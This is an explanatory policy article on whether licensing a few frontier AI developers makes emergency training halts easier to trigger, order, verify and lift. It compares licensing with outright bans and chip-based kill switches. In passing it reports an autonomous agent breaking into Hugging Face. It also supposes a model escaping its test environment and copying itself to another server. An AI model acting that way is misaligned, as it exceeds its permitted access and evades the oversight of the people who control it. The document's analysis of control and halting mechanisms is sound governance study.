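# Whether licensing only a few frontier AI developers makes a coordinated training halt easier

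## What a licensed frontier tier and a training halt are

Developers train large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by running huge numbers of calculations over text and other data in data centres full of specialised chips. Training the most capable models can take months. A frontier developer is a company or public body that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Governments, researchers and several frontier developers worry that such models could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, or could escape their developers' control.

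Some proposals would license a few supervised developers to train the most capable models and forbid everyone else from doing so. One argument for these proposals is that if a model in training turned out to be dangerous, authorities could order a halt and check compliance at a handful of known firms and sites rather than across many competitors. Opponents reply that the licensed developers might be strong enough to refuse, that their home governments might shield them, or that unlicensed rivals would use the time to catch up. As of December 2026, no international licence of this kind exists, so the evidence comes from formal models, from stops at AI companies in 2026 and from halts in other industries.

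### Training compute and the upper tier

Tiered schemes commonly sort AI work by training compute, the total number of calculations that go into training a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is an addition or multiplication of two numbers. Engineers estimate the total for a language model with the rule of thumb C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The six stands for roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to correct the parameters afterwards. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would therefore take 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Compute is an attractive measure largely because a regulator can make this estimate before a run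 begins. But it is only a proxy for capability, and better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability needs.

One draft treaty for a global compute cap, written as a template for governments, shows how such a scheme could work. It draws two lines. The Danger Threshold starts at 10^21 FLOP and the Moratorium Threshold at 10^24, a thousand times higher. Between the two, anyone developing or using a model has to show that they follow rules on matters such as information security, risk assessment, prediction of dangerous capabilities and outside audits. Above the Moratorium Threshold, member states prohibit development, deployment, transfer, possession and use, for civilians and militaries alike. The 70-billion-parameter model in the example falls in this upper band, so merely possessing it would be unlawful. Member states would review the Moratorium Threshold at least once a year,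 and a future international agency could lift it on compelling evidence that it knew how to build human-level and superhuman AI safely. (The draft counts 32-bit operations. Large training runs now mostly use shorter numbers, so inspectors would need a conversion rule.)

The draft has no licensees because it prohibits the upper band without exception. Licensing a few developers would add named exceptions and make the upper band a licensed tier, open only to developers that hold a permit with conditions. Each permit holder is a licensee. Everyone else is an outsider, whether they work lawfully below the tier, in a country that never joined, or in secret. A halt would suspend the exceptions, so the draft's flat prohibition would apply to the upper band until the halt ended.

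Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, describes a system in which developers register with a government body and follow set practices during training as well as after release. He separates three stages that could each need a licence: assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it. In his example, Microsoft would hold a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would hold one to train a model there and another to offer the result to customers. To bring about a halt, a regulator could suspend either the data centre's licence or the developer's. This kind of licence does not limit the number of holders. Smith sees a danger that overbroad or overcomplicated rules could lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies, whereas according to the argument about halts, having so few companies is an advantage.

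### Halts, pauses and pacing

A halt is a stop to training in the licensed tier. An emergency pause is a halt that authorities order immediately after an incident or discovery, and it is usually short. A conditional halt begins when a condition agreed in advance is met and ends when another is met. Three bills before the US Congress in late 2026 set out the power to order a halt in different ways. The table draws on the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) and, for the second bill, also on Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

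| Bill | Who orders the stop | What sets it off | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | A finding of "imminent catastrophic risk" | Development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | Certain catastrophic incidents | Slowdown or shutdown of systems that companies offer to others |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in the statute itself | The bill becoming law | Advanced AI development, until a federal safety agency exists |

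The first two would create emergency powers, but only the FRONTIER Act clearly covers training. The third is close to a conditional halt and states the condition for ending it.

Pacing means slowing AI development without stopping it. The economics blog Noahpinion uses the word for any intentional slowing of AI capabilities to buy time for other precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants developers to slow down enough to proceed safely. According to the Japanese outlet Mynavi News, in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), he would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successor, which is pacing. But he would also let authorities block the training of a model that reaches a set capability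 level without meeting the corresponding safety and security standards, which is a conditional halt for the developer concerned.

Anthropic's conduct that autumn was pacing, although many headlines called it a pause, because one company chose to slow one project. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Mynavi News reported that smaller research continued.

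Stopping training is also different from withdrawing a model from customers. A developer that stops training can keep selling its existing models. One that withdraws a model cuts off outside users but keeps the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, and can continue training the next one. The draft treaty's emergency plans separately cover stopping a training run around the moment it crosses the Moratorium Threshold and cutting off online access to a dangerous model. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public to download. A developer could also obey orders to stop training and withdraw a model, yet still use its best existing model internally to design a successor. The FRONTIER Act explicitly covers internal use.

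### The five steps of a halt

Any halt requires five steps: trigger, order, stopping, checking and restart. A scheme can handle one step well and make no provision for another.

The trigger is the event or finding that makes a halt due, and its wording determines which incidents count. The AI Kill Switch Act, as introduced by two members of Congress in July 2026, would probably not have covered the incident that prompted it. Two days before the bill's introduction, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill counts only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others, but Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the breach began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released.

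Next, somebody with authority has to order the halt. In practice, that authority lies with the host state, the country whose law and police reach a licensee's staff and data centres. An international body could declare a halt, but it would need the host state to enforce it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security would give the order after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A developer that defied an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, or at most about $600 million for a month. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, so a fine of that size would not by itself compel a large developer.

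Developers pretrain a model, then put it through further rounds of training, and researchers run small experiments throughout. A halt order has to state which of these activities must stop and whether a run may continue to a convenient stopping point. Developers routinely save copies of a partly trained model, so a stopped run can technically resume from the last copy.

Checking means that other parties confirm the stop. The detection lag is the time between a developer breaking a halt and the others discovering it, and the longer it is, the more the developer gains by cheating. Anthropic's delay shows why checking is difficult. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic observed that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. He accepted that some date had probably moved, because the company also disclosed a delay in its share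 prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But a prospectus is weak evidence for a rival deciding whether to stay stopped.

A training halt needs a condition for restarting and somebody to judge whether it has been met. Anthropic judges its own progress on security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), and it has said it will extend its delay if that progress falls short by January. The draft treaty is much stricter and would require its agency to have compelling evidence of safety before lifting the ban. Competitors that halt together need a restart condition they can all interpret the same way, because otherwise each has reason to suspect that another will declare it met first.

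### How many frontier developers there are

The signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement on safety controls, provide a usable list of US frontier developers as of 29 September 2026. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, which leaves five frontier developers. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign. Both companies train their own models, so a generous count would be seven.

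The Accord gives no basis for counting anyone else. In China, companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba train large general-purpose models, and France has Mistral. Whether they belong on the list depends on how far they trail the leaders and how much distance "near the highest capability" allows. Chip purchases are a poor guide to how many developers qualify. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes US licensing records that show approvals of 150,000 advanced chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba as of 11 May, but none had shipped by then. The count is five in the United States, give or take two, and an unsettled number in China and Europe. The US government could in principle stop all five American companies without a treaty, but an international licence becomes necessary once Chinese developers count.

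### The law in December 2026

No treaty licenses frontier training or obliges anyone to stop it. The most prominent US instrument, the Accord, is voluntary. Its signatories promised internal controls on their models during training and deployment, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a board committee. These commitments do not include stopping training. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The Accord may still gain some legal weight. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name* (2026) that voluntary commitments can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign.

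An executive order of 2 June 2026 created a second voluntary arrangement, under which developers may give the government up to 30 days to assess a new frontier model before sharing it with trusted partners. In *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the law firm Fenwick reads the order as barring officials from turning this arrangement into mandatory licensing. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finished the testing framework in August without publishing it. It was still unpublished in mid-October.

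Critics on both the left and the right think "voluntary" misdescribes what happened next. The progressive Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing", citing the export controls that in June forced Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models out of public access. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which apparently went to only a small set of US companies at the government's request. Their case is persuasive for release, but it does not establish that the government has power over training, because in both examples the government restricted who could use a finished model.

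Laws elsewhere also mainly regulate the release of models. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. China's 2023 interim measures require a security assessment and a filing for generative AI services that could sway public opinion.

American law could change soon. On 4 October President Trump set up an interagency Super Intelligence Force, whose recommendations are due around the start of February 2027. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), its head, Jay Clayton, has talked of mandatory incident reporting but also of "not holding people back". The three bills in the table lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, unless it passes them first. Democrats then take control of both houses, and Lau and colleagues report that one of the FRONTIER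 Act's two authors is already rewriting it, possibly without her Republican partner.

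## The case that a few licensed developers make a halt practical

To stop AI training in an emergency, officials need to know who is training, have the authority to stop them, and have people in place to confirm that they stopped. Supporters of a small licensed tier expect licensing to put most of this in place beforehand. A regulator that supervises three developers all year knows their sites and training plans, and its inspectors already have passes to the buildings. Without licences, officials would have to arrange all this during the emergency.

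The argument consists of five claims, and a scheme can satisfy some of them without the others.

### The five claims

The most obvious argument is that an order to three developers has fewer chances to fail than an order to twelve. Suppose each developer has a 95 percent chance of obeying, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them obey is then about 86 percent for three developers (0.95^3) and about 54 percent for twelve (0.95^12). Real developers watch one another, so these figures only illustrate how quickly the chance of at least one refusal grows with the number of developers.

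Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, writes that international governance can focus on 5 to 10 of the world's biggest companies, because almost nobody else can afford frontier training. He thinks a training run in 2030 could need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. The count depends on where one draws the line, however. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, cite the compute researcher Lennart Heim's estimate that probably 30 organisations could gather enough chips to train a leading model. A cap on licences would limit the number of frontier developers by law, however many companies had the money.

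Licensing would also put inspectors in data centres before a halt required them. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute points out that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same monitoring as halting it. Inspectors who already check that a licensee's training runs match its approved plans could check during a halt that no runs are taking place. Barnett adds that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

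Under Belfield's plan, however, a licensing scheme might run for years before it has inspectors. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs and data centres, auditors would later receive usage reports, and physical inspections would come last. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites and whose safeguards at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

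A licence can also state in advance what triggers a halt and what the developer must then do, which officials and companies would otherwise argue about while training continued. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would settle part of this beforehand. Government AI safety institutes (public bodies that test AI models) would evaluate each model above a compute threshold at set intervals during training. If they found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that the developer paused.

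Under their wording, the institutes should be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, but training pauses only if they find that it does. This leaves a gap, because the institutes may often be unable to establish either. Current tests cannot certify a system as safe, as the UK's institute has acknowledged. A permit could close the gap by requiring the developer to provide convincing evidence of safety before training continues. Somebody would still have to define "unacceptable". The US nuclear regulator has a numerical goal, a chance of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, but AI testing is a long way from supporting a number like that.

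A licensing authority can also threaten to withdraw a developer's permissions. A developer that faces only fines or contractual penalties can choose to pay and keep training, as Alaga and Schuett observe of contracts to pause in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Belfield would instead let developers accumulate advanced chips only if they comply. The threat of losing that right is serious over several years but weak over several days, because a developer can finish its current training run on the chips it already has.

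An emergency pause needs a permission requirement that covers chips already installed. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* (2025), Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute describes a system in which chips in any cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second would need regular permission from a remote supervisor to keep computing. A cluster running at that speed would take about 32 years to reach his proposed limit of 10^27 FLOP for a training run, so the rule would cover clusters far too small to break the limit alone.

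The remaining claim is that no lawful rival would gain from a halt, because the law would already bar unlicensed developers from training in that tier. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) make this point about a single international developer, which could study how to control powerful AI without being drawn into a race if everyone else's compute were capped globally. Aguirre's plan starts without such a cap. The US government would ask companies to stop any run above 10^27 FLOP and, because foreign developers would still be free to train, warn other countries that it may lift the pause if they do not follow.

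The claim about rivals holds only if the halt covers every licensee. Three licensees would compete lawfully with one another, so stopping only one would give the other two an advantage.

### One emergency pause, with and without licences

Suppose a model two months into training breaks out of its test environment and copies itself to another server. In one country, three licensees train at six registered sites. In another, twelve developers train wherever they like, some in their own data centres and some in rented ones. Both governments have an emergency power like the one in the FRONTIER Act, but the second country has no licences or other special rules for frontier training.

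Licences make it simpler to trigger a pause. Each licence lists a model's escape from a test environment among the events that require a pause, and obliges the developer to report an escape within, say, a day. If the developer keeps quiet, an inspector with access to the test results can report it. In the country without licences, the government relies on the developer or a whistleblower to come forward. Alaga and Schuett describe three ways for other developers to find out, which are directly from the company, through a public announcement, or through a third party such as an auditor that works for all of them. Only an auditor that runs the tests itself removes the need for a company to volunteer bad news. The other eleven developers may also be running different tests, or none, and could miss the same flaw in their own models.

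The regulator then sends the order to three companies, citing the clause in their permits. The clause covers all training in the tier, so nobody has to decide whose models resemble the one that escaped. Officials facing twelve unlicensed developers have to make a formal finding of danger, find out who has a large run under way and draft an order that fits all of them. To stop only similar models, they must also define similarity. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria, but leave the definition open. Any of the twelve could challenge the officials' definition in court. Licensees could sue as well, though a judge might ask why they had accepted the clause when they took the permit.

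Stopping a training run is technically easy, but there are disputes about which related activities should stop with it. Alaga and Schuett would have developers stop training and fine-tuning the model that failed, stop developing and releasing similar ones, restrict access to similar models already on the market, and publish no related research. They are less certain whether the research itself should stop. A permit can specify in advance which of these activities must stop and require each licensee to file a plan for how it will use its chips during a pause, such as serving existing customers. Twelve unlicensed developers would each have to interpret a hurriedly written order. Those that rent their computers are easier to halt in one respect, because a cloud company can cut off a customer that refuses to comply.

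Licences should help most with checking that training has stopped. Inspectors at the six registered sites know each cluster's usual power draw and workload, so they have a fair chance of noticing a run that continues under another name. Belfield describes one technique in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor learns nothing about the content of the computation. If the parties trust no such method, Barnett's last resort is to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they have no power, which would also end the paid services running on those chips. With inspectors already on site, it seems possible to detect a violation within days.

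In the other country, officials first have to find the sites. Scholefield and colleagues list some methods for doing this, including infrared satellite imaging, electricity records and customs data on chip shipments. Officials then have to negotiate entry with companies that worry about trade secrets, and they have no record of normal activity to compare against. Detection could easily take weeks.

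The comparison understates the work of inspecting the licensed system. Inspectors must also check that nobody except the three licensees is training, so they have to search beyond the six sites, using the same satellite images and customs records over the same territory as they would without licensing. They are likely to find less, however. If the law has kept everyone else out of the tier for years, the other nine companies should have no half-finished frontier runs to continue in secret, though they may still have the clusters if they went on buying chips for other work.

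To restart training, the regulator applies the tests written into the permits and lets all three licensees resume on the same day. Alaga and Schuett suggest making the tests for resuming harder than the ones that caused the pause. In the country without licences, the official who ordered the halt can lift it, but has no agreed test to apply. Eleven of the twelve developers had no accident, and Alaga and Schuett expect companies in that position to want to resume before the one that had the accident. The developers could vote on a restart date, although that might break antitrust law.

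### How much of this requires a closed tier

Much of the licensed country's advantage comes from supervision, which a government could apply whether there were three developers or twelve. Alaga and Schuett's coordinated pausing scheme is an example. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and if a model fails, its developer pauses. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models while the first investigates and adds safeguards. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold.

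Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of a scheme for pausing work when a model fails a test. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, or sign a contract with one another that penalizes those who don't pause. They could all hire the same auditor, who would test their models, alert the other developers when one failed, and decide when work could resume. Or the law could require both the tests and the pauses, with a regulator to enforce them. None of the versions restricts who may train. Alaga and Schuett consider the shared auditor close to the best compromise between what would be good for society and what developers might accept, but they eventually want legal requirements. They concede that no empirical evidence yet supports the scheme's benefits, and that under voluntary pausing, a single developer that doesn't take part might be enough to cause severe harm.

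Scholefield and colleagues would also let any developer train above their threshold if it passed the audits. Unlike several other proposals, theirs explicitly makes no exemption for an international research institute. They think the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) relies on control of the chip supply and of the chips themselves, so its "pause button" would not depend on having few developers. The paper does support combining inspection with enforcement because, in its account, rules get ignored if no one enforces them, and enforcing them without verification encourages secret cheating.

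Inspectors, triggers set in advance and the power to withdraw permission all require a capable regulator, but they don't require a limit on the number of developers. A closed tier is needed only to keep down the number of developers who must be told to halt and to ensure that they have no lawful rivals. Supervising three developers also takes fewer inspectors than supervising twelve, which matters if few people can audit a frontier training run.

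### The limiting case of one developer

The proposals that most directly use the need for a halt to justify exclusivity call for a single developer. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that fully halting unchecked progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, requires a monopoly for one central facility and a moratorium everywhere else. Their consortium, MAGIC, would keep its models under constant oversight and have methods ready to abort training at signs of dangerous capabilities. It would start with models no more capable than existing ones and move on only after proving them safe. If it could not, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. Member states would require cloud companies to block any training run outside MAGIC above a set limit, with 10^24 FLOP suggested.

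They also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, because a single centre might be slow and lack variety in its safety research. This is their closest option to a handful of licensees, and they warn that it would involve trade-offs in security and control.

The philosopher William MacAskill gives the halt a more modest role in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He wants at least a short-term monopoly on AGI, partly so that the developer can slow down, and he thinks halts of only a few months could be very valuable. Nine founding countries, led by the United States, would ban frontier training outside the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. His draft treaty sets the threshold for frontier training at 10^27 FLOP. He proposed all this tentatively and has since become more hesitant about it.

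A single project has no rival licensees, but its members still have to agree on a halt. In MacAskill's design, the United States holds 52 percent of the votes. Most decisions need a simple majority, and his list of major decisions that need two-thirds does not include pausing. If a pause therefore needs only a simple majority, the United States could order one alone and could also block one that every other member wanted. To protect the other founders, the design would give the leadership of each access to kill switches in the project's data centres. MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept this, and suggests a weaker variant in which each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy only its own.

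### Who argues from halting to a closed tier

The table separates the proposals that treat easier halting as a reason for exclusivity from those that only supply a premise.

| Proposal | Who may train at the top | Who can stop the training | Part in the halt argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | One international consortium | The consortium | States the argument |
| Forethought | One project run by a coalition | The coalition by vote, or a founder by kill switch | States the argument |
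| Miotti and Wasil | The same consortium as Hausenloy and colleagues | The consortium | States the claim about rivals |
| Belfield | Companies that accept oversight, perhaps 5 to 10 | National regulators | Premises: few companies, and chips as leverage |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Any developer that passes audits | Member states | Premise: tests and a duty to pause fixed in advance |
| Alaga and Schuett | Anyone | Developers, an auditor or a regulator | Premise: the steps of a joint pause |
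| Barnett | Nobody above a compute limit | Governments | Premise: the same monitoring serves slowing and halting |
| Keep the Future Human | Nobody above a compute limit until states lift it | The US government, later an international agency | Premise: hardware that needs regular permission |

Belfield's proposal comes closest to a scheme with several licensees, and he wants regulators to halt runs that break the rules, such as runs they were not notified of. But he presents the small number of companies as a reason that regulation in general is feasible, and his international agency would promote frontier AI as well as police it. He also proposes that the United States and its allies combine their frontier training in one joint project, for reasons such as legitimacy, security and safety.

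Among these proposals, only those that call for a single developer use the ease of halting as a reason for exclusivity. The case for three to ten licensees therefore extends an argument about one developer. The argument is somewhat weaker for several licensees, because they have to trust one another to stop.

### What the argument assumes

The argument assumes that the licensed tier can stay small and still cover dangerous work. Barnett reports estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A capability that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take about 10^25 in two years at the slow end, and less than 3 × 10^22 at the fast end. To keep that capability inside the tier, the regulator would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would then have to license or shut down the additional developers each reduction covered. Belfield describes a threshold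 that rises over time so that it affects only a few systems, but a regulator that raises the threshold to keep the tier small cannot also lower it to keep the same capability inside.

The case also depends on the halt coming before anyone finishes training a dangerous model. Training one may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but according to Barnett, a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. The weights of the largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Inspectors could therefore confirm that all large training runs had stopped without learning anything about copies of a finished model.

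Continued research could also weaken a halt. Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would need to limit AI research too, and research is harder to check than a data centre. Alaga and Schuett worry that developers would keep improving their methods on small models during a pause, then make a sudden jump in capability when large runs resumed.

The other assumptions concern people and governments. Licensees have to obey an order that may cost them billions, even though each is one of the very few organisations able to do the work. Host states have to enforce the order against companies they may regard as national assets, and let foreign inspectors watch, possibly at military sites. The regulator has to be willing to stop programmes it approved. Unlicensed developers have to remain far enough behind that the licensees can wait without being overtaken.

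## The rival views: license no one, or put the brake in the chips

A licensing system lets a few frontier developers keep operating and relies on being able to stop them in an emergency. Some researchers who want a dependable halt think this makes stopping needlessly hard. One proposal is to license nobody, so that no lawful developer is training at the frontier when danger appears. Another would let many developers train but build the means of stopping them into the chips and data centres, so that it would work regardless of who was using them.

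### A ban without exceptions

The most detailed plan for licensing no one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until they could do so safely, which might take decades.

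Nobody could train a new model above 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would need the coalition's approval and would train under its supervision. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using today's AI, including the many models trained above the new limit, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP).

To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps half that in practice, so 16 would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. Someone with a lawful, unmonitored cluster could therefore break the approval rule fairly easily but would struggle to break the ban.

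The coalition would also restrict research that could defeat the inspections or produce better AI algorithms, which could make up for the missing compute. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough to monitor through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Far fewer could lead a frontier project. *Article IX*, part of If Anyone Builds It's notes to a related draft treaty, cites an estimate by David Luan, who then led Amazon's AGI laboratory, that he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with an enormous compute budget.

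Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept all of this at once. Their staged version starts with transparency and confidence-building measures and works up to the full agreement. The related *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, also acknowledges that governments may prefer smaller first steps that don't yet shut down AI research. It describes its numerical limits as guesses.

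### Why a ban might be easier to keep

An inspector who finds a large training run in a licensed system has to check who is running it and whether a permit covers it, whereas under a ban any such run is a violation. The ban's advantage mostly disappears during a halt, because any large run then breaks the rules of a licensed system too. The two systems would then differ mainly in how quickly somebody could start training again.

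*Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it*, a 2026 essay, focuses on this difference. A government that holds chips and models allowed under the agreement can renounce it and use them however it likes. Training a more powerful model might take months, but fine-tuning an existing one (training it a little further for a particular purpose) could take days. The essay therefore favours a treaty that dismantles the AI chip industry, which goes well beyond the MIRI agreement.

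| Form of stop | What stays in place | What a violator has to do first | Rough delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt of licensed developers | Chips, teams and partly trained models | Load the last saved copy | Hours or days |
| MIRI agreement | Monitored chips and existing models | Take control of the chips, gather a team and train | Months |
| Ban with the chip industry dismantled | Knowledge of how to build AI | Rebuild factories and data centres | Years, perhaps over a decade |

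The delays in the first two rows follow from how developers train models, and a well-prepared violator could shorten the second. Scher and colleagues suggest a decade or more for the third. They acknowledge that leaving chips in place may give other countries too little time to respond to a breach, but they accept that risk so that people can keep the benefits of existing AI. They rely on inspections and a willingness to enforce the agreement.

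The essay's other main argument is that a licensing authority has to decide which runs are safe enough to permit, even though current tests cannot certify that. American and Chinese officials would each have reason to prefer tests that favoured their own models. Even if a model had to pass both countries' tests, its developer might fool the other country's tests more easily than anyone could write reliable ones. A fixed rule against further training leaves much less to negotiate.

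Scher and colleagues also argue that a licensed programme may stop too late if it keeps training until its tests show warning signs, because developers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. Governments would then have to control the use of the finished model as well as the training of new ones, which requires more intrusive inspections. Of the three arguments, this is the hardest for a licensing scheme to answer. A regulator can set cautious triggers for stopping, but the scheme exists to let some developers keep working near the point where stopping might be necessary.

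### What licensing offers that a ban does not

A defender of licensing could point out that the MIRI agreement also uses licences. Developers need approval for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and inspectors check that they use only approved methods. Officials would still argue about what to permit, but Scher and colleagues expect mistakes at this scale to do less harm.

Licensing may also return for the most advanced AI development. Scher and colleagues list the creation of a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously as one possible condition for ending the ban. Governments would then need a way to halt that project. MIRI's researchers could fairly answer that decades of safety research would make this problem much easier than it is now.

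Another objection, from a reader who commented on the essay, is that safety testing keeps development with visible companies, while a pause would shift it to rogue actors or secret projects. But a secret developer would break the rules of a licensing scheme too. Licensing helps only if it persuades some developers to work openly who would otherwise hide, or keeps the licensees so far ahead that a secret project has little to gain.

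A long ban also has to survive changes of government and international crises. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) notes that Russia and the United States kept their START nuclear agreements going for decades, but the last one expired in 2026 after a suspension over Ukraine. It also says the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. If an AI ban collapsed the same way, the race would resume. Advocates of dismantling the chip industry answer that governments could negotiate again during the years it would take to rebuild the industry.

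The most serious difficulty is getting governments to agree. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist, and that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The essay sets political obstacles aside before it claims that stopping is easier. That is reasonable for comparing two agreements already in force, but a government choosing between them also has to consider which one others will sign. Licensing is probably easier to start because it lets some companies and countries keep a frontier industry, though a ban is probably easier to maintain, particularly if it also removes the chips.

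A ban is not really an alternative to licensing for an emergency pause of a few weeks, because a government that has broken up its frontier teams cannot restart them the following month if the alarm proves false. Under licensing, the regulator can restore the developers' permits.

### Plan A: many developers, watched through their chips

Some proposals call for governments to build an off switch for AI before deciding to use it. The switch would consist of the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI work internationally. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a similar "pause button."

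If the switch acts on chips, a government doesn't need a short list of developers. According to Astral Codex Ten, only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few factories can make them. The argument for dealing with a handful of known firms still applies, but to chip suppliers and the owners of large data centres rather than to developers.

The fullest proposal of this kind is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It is a story, which the group presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

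The two governments first declare their data centres and temporarily stop all new training. Chip companies then sell only to licensed customers, and each country sends inspectors to the other's data centres. The group estimates that investigators could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, mostly because large data centres are hard to hide. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek later resume training under a limit on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate. They pause again in the mid-2030s, when AI has reached about the level of the best human experts, and use those systems to work on safety.

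Plan A licenses chip buyers and the facilities that house the chips, but it does not limit the number of frontier developers. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) in an interview that a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be terrible, and that other companies and countries should be able to catch up. Each country would regulate its own companies while the other countries checked what they were doing.

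The plan also requires frontier developers to publish their research and training methods, but not their models' weights. Rivals could then notice a dangerous method early and object to it. Publication should also slow research somewhat, because a company gains less from a discovery that its competitors can copy. This slowdown may be small. According to a comment under the group's announcement, one of its members has since agreed on a podcast that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

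Supervising so many developers could be difficult even if they all published. Another commenter imagined an Indian company releasing a vague paper about a new training method. By the time an overworked American regulator with 200 staff understands the paper, European and American companies have copied the method, and no government thinks it is worth a diplomatic fight. The commenter was arguing for dismantling the chip industry, but the scenario also supports a small licensed tier, because the regulator would have fewer papers to read and fewer companies to question.

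### Kill switches held by a rival country

Plan A lets the number of chips keep growing during the slowdown, which would make a collapse of the agreement more dangerous. Kokotajlo expects that the two countries could then race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before. His group therefore wants the data centres built under the agreement to be destroyed if it collapses.

One way to arrange this is to give each country kill switches for the other's new data centres. Another is to build those data centres where the rival could easily seize them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The owner would destroy its chips rather than let the rival take them. The group calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

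Unlike a licence, a kill switch held by a rival country works even if the developer refuses to stop and its home government protects it. Chinese officials with such a switch could shut down an American data centre without relying on an American regulator. In MacAskill's single international project, the founding members would hold the kill switches, whereas Plan A gives them to the rival country because it has the most reason to use them.

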